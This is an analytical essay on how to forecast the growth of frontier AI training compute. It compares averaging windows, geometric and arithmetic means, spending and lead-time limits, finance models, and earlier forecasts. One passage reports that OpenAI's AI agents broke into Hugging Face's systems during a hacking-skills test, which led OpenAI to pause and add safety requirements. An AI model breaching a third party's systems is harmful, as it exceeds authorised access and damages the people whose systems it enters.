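The growth rate without longer training runs depends on the sample. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and dividing out the 1.4x from longer runs leaves 3.6x, well above the 2.7x for frontier models since 2018. Epoch AI points out that developers could compensate with more chips. To stay at 5x a year without longer runs, they would have to increase the combined speed of their training chips by 5x a year instead of 3.6x.

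### What developers can pay for

The spending argument is older. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly 11x a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, compared this with the price of computing, which was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

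Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. The trend would reach that ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, could sustain the trend for 5 to 6 years. Even specialised hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years without a drastic change in the economy.

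Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute* (2022), published by CSET, the same Georgetown center as Lohn's later brief. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, training one model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, since by the end of 2025 a single model would need every accelerator in every data center for three years. A tenfold error in the estimated number of chips would change that date by only a year.

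The trend is so steep that errors in the inputs hardly matter in these calculations. At 11x a year, a tenfold error amounts to less than a year of growth. The argument was therefore strong evidence that the trend had to end, but it did not show how fast compute would grow afterward.

Training compute now grows more slowly, at 5x a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5x a year. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4x, so spending accounts for ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 78%, of the growth. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025 and raw capacity by over 200%, which puts spending's share at about 80%. Training compute would grow only about 1.4x a year if training budgets stopped growing, and 2.9x if they doubled every year.

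The largest developers have also been growing by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the stock and kept growing 4x a year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total. Maintaining 4x a year would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

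### Longer waits for larger projects

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025), Edelman and Ho argue that growth will slow before developers reach any ceiling on spending. They expect investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time and to check the returns after each increase. Larger investments have longer lead times, meaning a longer wait from planning a project to deploying the resulting model.

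| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
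| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho summarise this as about one additional year for every tenfold increase in scale. They estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion at the time, was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to around 2035.

A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, so adding one year for each tenfold increase would push the date only to about 2032. The rest of the delay occurs because Edelman and Ho let the longer waits accumulate as the stock grows. In their projection, the stock grows about 1.5x a year on average.

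Edelman and Ho's main estimate of one year is loose. At one point they consider the possibility of an increase of 4 months "instead of 8 months". They also note that xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. And because the argument applies to a developer's whole stock of compute, developers could keep expanding training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of that stock.

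So far there is little sign of the slowdown. OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 2.2x between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3x a year.

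According to Epoch AI's dashboard, developers can build a gigawatt data center in about two years, counting from the start of visible construction. That figure excludes the planning and financing that come before construction and the model training that comes after, so it is compatible with the two to three years in the table.

### Replacing the past rate with a company's plans

Edelman and Ho start from a past growth rate and then delay it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker instead use OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. To convert dollars to FLOP, they assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. The resulting path follows the old trend until about 2028 and then flattens.

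Their aim is to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. They convert growth in compute into growth in the time horizon with a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

All four growth rates are logarithmic, and compute here includes experiments as well as training. If compute drives algorithmic progress as well as the size of training runs, halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. With slower compute growth, AI systems that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them takes place after 2028, when compute is growing slowly.

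The delay depends heavily on how compute translates into capability. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. But the model rules out rapid progress from AI research labor alone. In a later assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a recent speed-up to AI's use in research, which casts doubt on that assumption.

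A forecast of compute alone depends only on the spending path, which still contains averages. Whitfill and colleagues extend that path beyond 2030 at the rate OpenAI forecast for 2029–2030, which amounts to an averaging window of one future year. OpenAI's plans for the nearer future also point to slower growth, though not a sharp fall. It expects its data center capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025.

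### When developers choose to wait

Developers may also slow down even when they have the money and chips to continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold.

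OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, after adding new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A large model still came out soon afterwards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 chips.

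A short pause has little effect on a long forecast. If compute is growing 5x a year, a two-week delay leaves it 6% lower on any later date. But a pause can distort the growth rate measured over a recent window. A three-month delay near the end of a two-year window would lower the measured rate from 5x to 4.1x a year, and a forecaster who compounded 4.1x would be assuming a similar delay every two years. A historical average can't give the probability of the next pause, which depends on incidents, safety tests and decisions by a few companies.

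Some safety measures instead use compute for as long as they are in place. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. That leaves less compute for other work, but it lowers the growth rate only while the share used for monitoring is rising.

### Every cause has its own averaging window

The main reply to these arguments is that projecting the causes still requires extrapolation. A forecaster who splits growth into three parts has to extrapolate three trends, and each raises the same questions about windows and breaks as the total. Carey's range, for instance, depended on the period used to measure hardware prices, which fell tenfold every 4 years over the long run but tenfold every 12 years in the recent period.

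Chip price-performance is an example. Epoch AI calculated how much performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar, on average, in each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Growth if compounded for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06x | 1.3-fold |
| First and last quarters only | 1.40x | 5.4-fold |
| Log-linear fit, 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 7.3-fold |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | about 2x | about 32-fold |

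The 90% interval for the log-linear fit is 1.36x to 1.66x, which excludes the rates for both shorter periods. Price-performance was nearly flat while buyers kept purchasing chips of the same generation, then rose quickly as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips grew to a majority of spending. It makes little sense to compound either rate alone, because the first period leaves out the change of generation and the second consists mostly of it. An averaging window should cover complete generations, but three years of data contain only one change of generation.

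Chip speed has a similar problem. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4x a year since 2018 becomes 1.6x if the data start in 2017, which would nearly double the projected contribution of faster chips over five years. The growth rate also depends on what is measured. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that speed doubled every 1.43 years (1.6x a year) for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years (1.5x a year) for 32-bit numbers. Memory size and bandwidth grew only about 1.2x a year, so a chip's quoted speed may overstate what it adds to a training run.

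Forecasts based on causes have also tended to predict slowdowns too early. Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that growth of about 11x a year could not last. But CSET also said in 2022 that the slowdown "may have already begun", and a forecast of much less than 4x a year on that basis would have been too low for GPT-4 and Grok 4. The assumed spending limits were not firm either. OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 is two and a half times the $20 billion Carey allowed for the largest private experiment, although training runs are only part of that budget.

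The limit on run length also depends on past rates, so it is less firm than its formula makes it look. If algorithmic progress stays at 3x a year, the limit is 10.4 months using the price-performance trend from before mid-2024 and 6.7 months using the trend since then. With run length growing 1.4x a year, developers would reach the 10.4-month limit around December 2027 but would already have passed the 6.7-month limit in about August 2026.

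## Whether training compute behaves like a series of financial returns

Most of the formulas for choosing between the arithmetic and geometric means come from finance, and they depend on assumptions about how returns behave. Jacquier, for example, treats each year's log return as an independent draw from a normal distribution with a constant mean and variance. Independence means that a good year doesn't change the chance that the next one will be good. The formulas also assume that the analyst knows each year's return, which is a safe assumption for stock prices.

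Nobody appears to have published a direct test of these assumptions on training compute, so whether they hold can only be inferred from how developers build models and how Epoch AI estimates their compute.

### Compounding and the length of the record

Compounding carries over without difficulty, so log growth rates add for compute as they do for a portfolio.

A result about precision also carries over. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that the precision of an average return depends on how many years the data cover, not on how many observations they contain. Suppose the data cover h years and the analyst cuts them into n equal intervals. If σ² is the yearly variance, log growth in each interval has variance σ²h/n, so the variance of the estimated yearly rate is

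n × (σ²h/n) / h² = σ²/h

Dividing the same period into more intervals doesn't make the estimate of average growth more precise. American stocks had a yearly standard deviation of 20.4% over the 52 years that Merton studied, so the standard error of their average yearly return is 2.8 percentage points whether the analyst uses daily or annual prices. For the same reason, if training compute follows a random walk, adding more models from the same years hardly improves the estimate of its growth rate.

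Compute grows much faster relative to its volatility than stocks do, though. At the S&P 500's long-run average and volatility, it takes about 15 years of data for the average log return to reach twice its standard error. For compute growing 4.3x a year, with the illustrative standard deviation of 0.8, it takes just over one year. So compute is undoubtedly growing, but it is unclear whether it grows 3x or 5x a year.

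Finance doesn't settle which averaging window to use either. When Merton shortened a 16-year period to 13 years, his estimate of the average excess return changed by 44%. He took this as a reason to use the longest history available, but cautioned that it may be unreasonable to assume that nothing changed over such a long period. Forecasters of training compute face the same trade-off and have far less data.

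The assumption of constant variance fails even for stocks. In Merton's data, the monthly variance of 1930–1934 was more than 16 times that of 1962–1966. Returns from calm years give a more precise estimate of the average, so Merton gave them more weight, which raised the estimated excess return from 8.15% to 10.36% a year. Compute forecasters could use the same method, since some of their observations are also much noisier than others.

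### Errors in the estimates

The clearest difference between training compute and stock prices is that compute is harder to observe. For example, training compute could grow exactly 4x a year while the published estimates are alternately twice and half the true value.

| Year | True compute | Estimate | Measured growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
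| 3 | 64 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 512 | 16 |

The arithmetic mean of the measured factors is 8.5x a year and the geometric mean is 4x. Compounding the arithmetic mean over five years predicts growth of about 44,000-fold, but true growth is 1,024-fold. The arithmetic mean is too high because using it assumes that the swings in measured growth are real, and in this example they are entirely error.

Random errors have the same effect. If e is the error in the logarithm of an estimate, measured log growth in year t is

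g + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

where g is the true rate. Errors with standard deviation u add 2u² to the yearly variance. If they are normally distributed and independent of one another, they multiply the arithmetic mean by exp(u²) on average. The 90% interval that Epoch AI gives its "Confident" records, a factor of 3 either way, corresponds to u = 0.67. Steady growth of 4x a year would then have a measured arithmetic mean of about 6.2x. For "Likely" records, with a factor of 10 either way, it would be about 28x. The inflation is smaller if successive estimates share an assumption, such as the same guess at utilisation, because the shared part cancels.

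Errors at the ends of the window still affect the geometric mean. If the series in the table stopped at year 3, the geometric mean would be 2.5x a year, while a log-linear fit would give 3.0x. A longer window shrinks this error, but the arithmetic mean stays inflated however long the window is.

Measurement error also reverses the other half of Merton's result, that more frequent observations make a variance estimate more precise. Merton calculates that the estimate's typical error is about 19 times larger with annual stock data than with daily data. For compute, shorter intervals make the estimate worse, because the measured growth over each interval includes the errors in two compute estimates, however short the interval is. If the real yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the compute estimates have errors of 0.49, annual data give a yearly standard deviation of 0.8 and quarterly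 data give 1.4. An error of 0.49 is a factor of 1.6, which is less than Epoch AI allows for its best-documented records.

Merton's weighting is more useful here. If errors in the estimates were the only noise, a "Speculative" record should get about a tenth of the weight of a "Confident" one in a log-linear fit. Developers have recently become more secretive, so this fit would give less weight to the newest models, much as a longer window does.

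### Jumps, records and ceilings

Real changes in compute can produce the same pattern as errors. If a developer trains one very large model and then spends two years selling access to it, its training compute will jump and then pause. If we count only GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4, and take the largest of them released by the end of each year from 2020 to 2025, the yearly growth factors are 1, 1, 67, 1 and 25. Their arithmetic mean is 19x and their geometric mean is 4.4x. A fuller list of models would be smoother, but as long as releases are irregular, some of the difference between the two means comes from the timing of releases rather than the distribution of future growth.

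Unlike a stock price, which can halve in a year, that series of yearly maxima cannot fall, because it is also a series of records. This restriction hardly matters over a full year, since with growth of 4.3x a year and a standard deviation of 0.8, the normal distribution gives only a 3.5% chance of a fall. The chance is 18% for a single quarter, so a quarterly series of records would contain many quarters of zero growth where the normal distribution would give small declines.

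Overestimates and underestimates also affect records differently. An overestimated model becomes the record and stays there, while an underestimated leader may not appear as a record at all. If an analyst overestimated a frontier model's compute 300-fold, as may have happened with AlphaGo Zero, that model would hold the record for about four years at true growth of 4x a year. Epoch AI's trend for the top ten models is less vulnerable to such errors because it does not rest on a single model.

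Budgets and chip supply limit how large training compute can get, which affects the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean. In the worked example with a median of 4.3x a year, compute grows more than 100,000-fold over five years (10x a year) in fewer than 1% of outcomes, but those outcomes contribute 28% of the expected value.

Developers also plan their compute years ahead, so outsiders can partly predict it. Merton notes that the efficient-market hypothesis implies that nobody can forecast the unexpected part of a stock's return from information already available. If investors knew that a share would rise next year, they would buy it now and the price would rise at once. No such trade removes the predictable part of compute growth. A half-built data center is good evidence about training runs over the next year or two, and a forecaster who uses that evidence should make smaller errors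 at short horizons than the past volatility of growth suggests.

### Autocorrelation and the variance ratio

Autocorrelation is the correlation between growth in one period and growth in a later one. It is zero if the shocks are independent. Errors in the compute estimates make it negative, because overestimating one year's compute raises measured growth that year and lowers it the next. If true growth is steady and the errors are random, measured growth in neighbouring years has an autocorrelation of −0.5.

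Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, tested for autocorrelation by comparing variances over different intervals. The variances of independent shocks add, so growth over two years should have twice the variance of growth over one. The variance ratio compares the actual variance with this prediction:

VR(q) = variance of q-year log growth / (q × variance of one-year log growth)

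A random walk has a variance ratio of 1 at every q. In general, the ratio is approximately

VR(q) = 1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/q)ρ₁ + (1 − 2/q)ρ₂ + … + (1/q)ρ_q₋₁]

where ρₖ is the autocorrelation between years that are k years apart. For two years this reduces to 1 + ρ₁. Negative autocorrelation therefore pushes the ratio below 1, and positive autocorrelation pushes it above.

When the variance ratio is below 1, yearly variance overstates long-run uncertainty. As an extreme example, suppose measured compute grows by factors of 1, 16, 1 and 16 in four successive years. Yearly log growth is always 1.39 above or below its average, so a forecaster who assumed independent shocks would expect a two-year forecast to miss by a typical factor of 7. But growth over any two successive years is 16-fold, so the variance ratio is 0.

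A more realistic case combines real shocks with a standard deviation of 0.4 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.49. Measured yearly growth then has a standard deviation of 0.8, the same as in the random-walk examples. But real shocks accumulate and errors do not, so measured growth over five years has a variance of 5 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.24 = 1.28. Independent shocks alone would give 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so the variance ratio is 0.4.

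Jacquier shows that when returns are autocorrelated, the correction that turns the geometric log rate into expected growth is half the yearly variance times the variance ratio. For compute, only real shocks should count, not measurement error, so the correction is 0.08 instead of 0.32. Expected growth is then 4.6x a year, close to the median of 4.3x, whereas the measured arithmetic mean would be about 5.9x. The choice of which mean to compound therefore matters much less if most of the measured volatility is error.

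A boom in investment or a new generation of chips can instead create positive autocorrelation by lifting growth for several years in a row. The way analysts build the series can have the same effect. Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging a random walk within each year makes successive yearly changes look correlated, and the correlation approaches 0.25 when each average covers many observations. An analyst who averages the log compute of all models released in a year would therefore see some persistence even if none existed.

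Stocks show both patterns at once. Using 1,216 weeks of returns from 1962 to 1985, Lo and MacKinlay found an autocorrelation of 30% for an equally weighted stock index, although those of individual stocks were generally negative. They rejected the random walk in every subperiod, mostly because of small companies, and neither infrequent trading nor changing volatility could fully explain the result. Compute may well behave similarly, with jumps and pauses at each developer but persistent fast or slow periods across the industry.

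The compute data cover too few years to show whether training compute follows a random walk. For a random walk, the standard error of the measured autocorrelation is about 1/√n, where n is the number of observed changes. The standard error is 0.03 for 1,216 weekly changes and 0.27 for 14 annual changes. With 14 years of compute data, any two-year variance ratio from about 0.5 to 1.5 is consistent with a random walk.

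### The dispute over mean reversion in stocks

Researchers disagree about whether stock returns are negatively autocorrelated over long periods. Lo and MacKinlay cite Fama and French's finding that they are, and that past returns predict 25 to 40% of the variation in long-horizon returns. *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices* (1988) also reports temporary components in prices, and concludes that changes in the returns investors require for bearing risk probably do not explain them. If such components are large, prices that have risen unusually far tend to fall back, and stocks are less risky over decades than their yearly volatility implies. Lo and MacKinlay found no support for such mean reversion in their weekly data, where returns were positively autocorrelated.

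Pastor and Stambaugh accept that mean reversion reduces long-run variance but argue that other uncertainties more than offset it for an investor. They divide the variance of long-run returns into five parts:

- the ordinary unpredictable shocks;
- mean reversion, the only part that lowers the total;
- uncertainty about how expected returns will change;
- uncertainty about what the expected return is now;
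- uncertainty about the other parameters of the process.

With 206 years of American data, the variance per year of returns is at least 1.3 times as high over 50 years as over one year. Pastor and Stambaugh infer from survey answers that the typical chief financial officer also believes the variance per year is higher over longer periods, at least twice as high for ten-year returns as for one-year returns.

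They reconcile the two sides of the dispute by separating two meanings of variance. Someone who knew the true parameters might correctly say that stocks are less volatile over long periods. Investors do not know them and have to allow for that uncertainty as well. In the simplest case, with independent returns and a known variance σ², an investor who has T years of data and looks k years ahead faces a variance per year of

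σ² × (1 + k/T)

Multiplying by k gives σ²(k + k²/T), which is Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology forecasts. Finance and technology forecasting therefore use the same expression for the added uncertainty from not knowing the growth rate.

That increase in variance is much larger for compute. Forecasting stocks 50 years ahead from 206 years of data multiplies the variance by 1.24, while forecasting compute five years ahead from six years of data multiplies it by 1.83.

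Estimation errors complicate the sum, because the error in the latest value affects both the starting point of the forecast and the growth rate. If s is the standard deviation of the real shocks, a forecast over H years from a window of T years has an error variance of

s²(H + H²/T) + u²[(1 + H/T)² + (H/T)²]

when the forecaster compounds the geometric mean. With s = 0.4, u = 0.49 and a six-year window, this is 0.52 one year ahead, 2.4 five years ahead and 6.6 ten years ahead. Per year of horizon, the figures are 0.52, 0.49 and 0.66. The errors make long forecasts look relatively safer at first, but uncertainty about the growth rate has taken over by ten years. Negative autocorrelation is therefore no reason to trust long extrapolations from short windows.

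### Technology costs as a closer model

Farmer and Lafond's study of technology costs is a better guide to compute growth than stock returns are, because it tested a forecasting method on many short, imperfect series of exponential change. It covered 53 technologies, from transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing to industrial chemicals, beer and milk, and many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly values.

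Farmer and Lafond's basic model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost. They tested it by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates using only the data available then. At each date they averaged the five latest yearly changes in log cost, projected that average up to 20 years ahead, and compared the projection with actual costs. This is equivalent to compounding the geometric mean of a five-year window. The test produced 6,391 forecasts.

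To pool these forecasts, they divided each error by the volatility of the technology concerned, estimated from the same five changes. Without this step, DNA sequencing, with a yearly standard deviation of 0.83, would have swamped milk, with 0.02. The model predicts that the mean squared error, in these units, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

for a window of m yearly changes and a horizon of τ years. The first factor is the price of having to estimate the volatility too. With m = 5 it doubles the error, and the formula gives 2.4 one year ahead, 20 five years ahead and 200 twenty years ahead.

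The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to positive autocorrelation. In their extended model, each year's change also includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and θ = 0.63 fitted the errors at all 20 horizons. Because forecasts from overlapping periods are not independent, they checked the fit by simulating the whole data set thousands of times and forecasting each simulated version the same way. A model without autocorrelation clearly failed this test.

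The size of θ is less certain than its sign. The estimates for individual technologies averaged only 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors, and Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that such short series give poor estimates of it.

For compute, this persistence has the opposite effect to errors in the estimates. The table compares three processes that each produce a measured yearly standard deviation of 0.8 and median growth of 4.3x a year. The forecasts use a six-year window.

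| Source of the yearly variation | Autocorrelation of neighbouring years | Five-year variance ratio | Expected growth per year, if the rate is known | Typical error of a five-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 0 | 1.0 | 5.9x | factor of 11 |
| Smaller shocks plus errors in the estimates | −0.38 | 0.4 | 4.6x | factor of 5 |
| Persistent shocks with θ = 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 7.4x | factor of 23 |

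Fourteen years of data are not enough to reliably distinguish these three, yet expected growth over five years is more than ten times as large in the last row as in the second. The median is the same in all three, which is a strong practical argument for the geometric mean. Farmer and Lafond also forecast the median.

Technology costs resemble training compute more than stock prices do in several other ways. No market removes predictable changes from them. Their drift is often large relative to their noise, with an average yearly change of about twice the standard deviation for transistors, compared with half the standard deviation for stocks. The data are also imperfect, since a 1990 television is not the same product as a 1950 one. Farmer and Lafond measured errors on real forecasts, so those errors already include the effects of poor data and occasional breaks, which a formula from finance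 would leave out.

In their results, random-walk forecasts were on average more accurate than forecasts from a fixed trend, especially at short horizons. This favours starting a projection from the latest value rather than from the fitted line. Training compute may be an exception when the latest value is a poor estimate, because a forecast from the fitted line depends less on any one AI model.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Farmer and Lafond forecast costs, while training compute is a quantity. It grows partly because computing gets cheaper, but mostly because developers spend more. Only the falling cost of computing resembles the series in the study. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. A forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from its production history would have been far too optimistic. They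 also extrapolated solar energy's 42.5% yearly growth, reaching 20% of the world's energy use by 2027, but had no good error estimates for that kind of forecast.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, uses the same hindcasting method, again with five-year windows, to test whether cumulative production predicts cost. It avoids the problem by assuming that the forecaster knows future production. Doing the same for training compute would mean assuming that future spending is known, and spending is the hardest part to forecast.

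Even for costs, progress tended to be slightly slower than the method predicted at horizons beyond 11 years. Spending on compute faces firmer limits than falling costs do, so a long-range compute forecast probably overestimates growth by more.

Nobody can repeat the test properly on compute either. One series of 15 yearly values allows 45 forecasts from five-year windows, but only five of them are for exactly five years ahead, and those five overlap. Treating each developer as a separate series would add forecasts, but their errors would not be independent. Farmer and Lafond's error formula, including its allowance for persistence, is therefore a reasonable starting point for compute, though the evidence for it comes from other technologies.

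### The conditions compared

The entries for compute are inferences, except where Epoch AI's fits bear on them directly.

| Condition | Equities | Training compute | What its failure does to the choice of mean and window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth compounds | Holds | Holds | Does not fail, so log growth rates are the right quantity to average |
| Only more years make the average more precise | Holds | Holds for a random walk, but extra models help if they scatter around a trend | Makes a short window with many models more useful |
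| Shocks are independent | Fails somewhat, with different signs over weeks and years | Probably fails, in both directions | Negative autocorrelation brings expected growth closer to the geometric mean, and positive autocorrelation moves it away |
| The mean is constant | Doubtful and hard to test | Fails for frontier and language models | Favours a shorter window or a combination of windows, whichever mean the forecaster uses |
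| The variance is constant | Fails | Unknown, but the quality of the estimates varies | Favours giving noisy observations less weight, and makes the arithmetic mean less reliable |
| Analysts observe values accurately | Holds | Fails | Inflates the arithmetic mean and favours a long window or a log-linear fit |
| Values can fall as well as rise | Holds | Fails for a series of records | Favours fitting all frontier models instead of averaging yearly records |
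| Growth has no nearby ceiling | Holds approximately | Fails over long horizons | Lowers expected growth more than the median, and makes any past average too high once the ceiling binds |
| Public plans do not predict growth | Holds approximately | Fails for the next year or two | Favours using known plans first and an average only for later years |

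## How earlier forecasts turned out, and what each choice implies for 2030

Three extrapolations of training compute are now old enough to compare with later models. OpenAI published a very steep trend in 2018. In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected compute decades ahead. In 2024, Epoch AI checked whether growth of 4x to 5x a year would have led from GPT-3 to the largest models of 2023. The three extrapolations used different windows and samples, so their errors are some evidence about both choices.

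### OpenAI's trend for 2012–2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. In the trend fitted to its data, compute doubled every 3.43 months, or grew 11.3x a year. (The original text, which AI Impacts reproduces, says 3.5 months, and the current version says 3.4.) The fit used about 15 well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time.

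The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Compute for the largest run had doubled about ten times from 2015 to 2018, but it doubled less than once over the next three years. By early 2021, a run that kept up with OpenAI's trend would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. Carey, who doubted that the trend could last, had estimated that it could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years, but it ended even sooner.

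The error is larger if the forecast starts from AlphaGo Zero, the latest record at the time, instead of the fitted line. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, long enough for 525-fold growth at OpenAI's rate. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, by the estimates of the time, so the forecast would have been 350 times too high.

A shorter window would not have helped, because ten doublings in three years is 10x a year, nearly the same as the rate for all six years. A much longer window would have given a far lower rate. OpenAI later added results going back to 1959, with a doubling time of about two years until 2012. Averaging the log growth rates from 1959 to 2018 gives about 1.7x a year. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at that rate overestimates GPT-3's training compute by a factor of only 2.6 and underestimates GPT-4's by a factor of six. OpenAI's original rate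 overestimates GPT-4's by a factor of nearly 5,000. The long average did better mostly by luck, since it mixes two eras that forecasters would normally treat separately.

Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI fitted a single line to two separate trends. In their data, the compute used by ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 1,500-fold over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That leaves a factor of about 200 of OpenAI's figure unexplained. They also found that a new group of large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the rest. A one-time jump of that size would account for the missing factor, but fitting a single line turned it into a permanently higher growth rate.

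Errors in the estimates may also have contributed. If Epoch AI's later figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, the system used about 300 times less compute than first estimated, and growth since AlexNet was about 1,000-fold, or 4x a year. That correction would not remove the steep trend by itself, because the largest of OpenAI's other worked examples, a 2016 translation system, used 13,600 times as much compute as AlexNet, or growth of nearly 11x a year over four years. But that estimate includes a factor of 32, OpenAI's rough allowance for the extra data used in the production system.

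OpenAI said that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but it did not forecast that the trend would continue, and it said that past trends could not show how long it would last. It did underestimate how soon growth could reach absolute limits. It thought they were far away because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. At 11.3x a year and constant prices, hardware costs for the largest run would grow from $5 million to about $1 trillion in five years.

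### The 2022 projection for 2025

In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected for Epoch AI that the largest model in 2025 would use between 10²⁵·³ and 10²⁶·¹ FLOP, with a median of 10²⁵·⁹. Grok 4 used about 10²⁶·⁷ FLOP, which is about six times the median and 3.6 times the top of the range.

The size of the error depends on which month the projection is compared with. At the start of 2025, the largest model with a compute estimate was still Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the projection 1.6 times too high. In February, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly six times the projection. If the projection is for January and is extended to July at about 4x a year, it is three times too low for Grok 4.

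We need to check the forecast's starting level before blaming its growth rate for the miss. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla did not publish their starting level, but their growth rate of 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year implies 6 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to large-scale models reached 8 × 10²³ FLOP at about that time, so the starting level was reasonable for a large model. However, a line through many large models will usually run below the model trained with the most compute, which may explain a small part of the miss.

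The compute used in the largest known training run was 8 × 10²³ FLOP at the start of 2022 and grew 4.0x a year until the end of 2024, almost exactly the projected rate. Grok-3 then raised the record ninefold, and that single jump caused nearly all of the projection's error.

Its range was too narrow to allow for such jumps. The simulations varied the long-run growth rates and the reversion date but included no shocks in individual years. Under a random walk with s = 0.8 and a twelve-year window, the typical error 3.5 years ahead is a factor of 5.5, so a miss by a factor of six would not be unusual. The range also extended further down than up, probably because the scenarios allowed for a slowdown but not an acceleration.

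Sevilla and colleagues had published several growth rates by February 2022, so we can check how forecasts using the other rates would have done from the same starting level.

| Rate available in February 2022 | Growth per year | Forecast for January 2025, compared with 5 × 10²⁵ | Forecast for July 2025, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone models, 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 1.4 times too high | 3.5 times too low |
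| Milestone models, 2016–2022 | 3.5x | 1.5 times too low | 8 times too low |
| Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 5 times too low | 33 times too low |
| OpenAI's trend, 2012–2018 | 11.5x | 25 times too high | 8 times too high |

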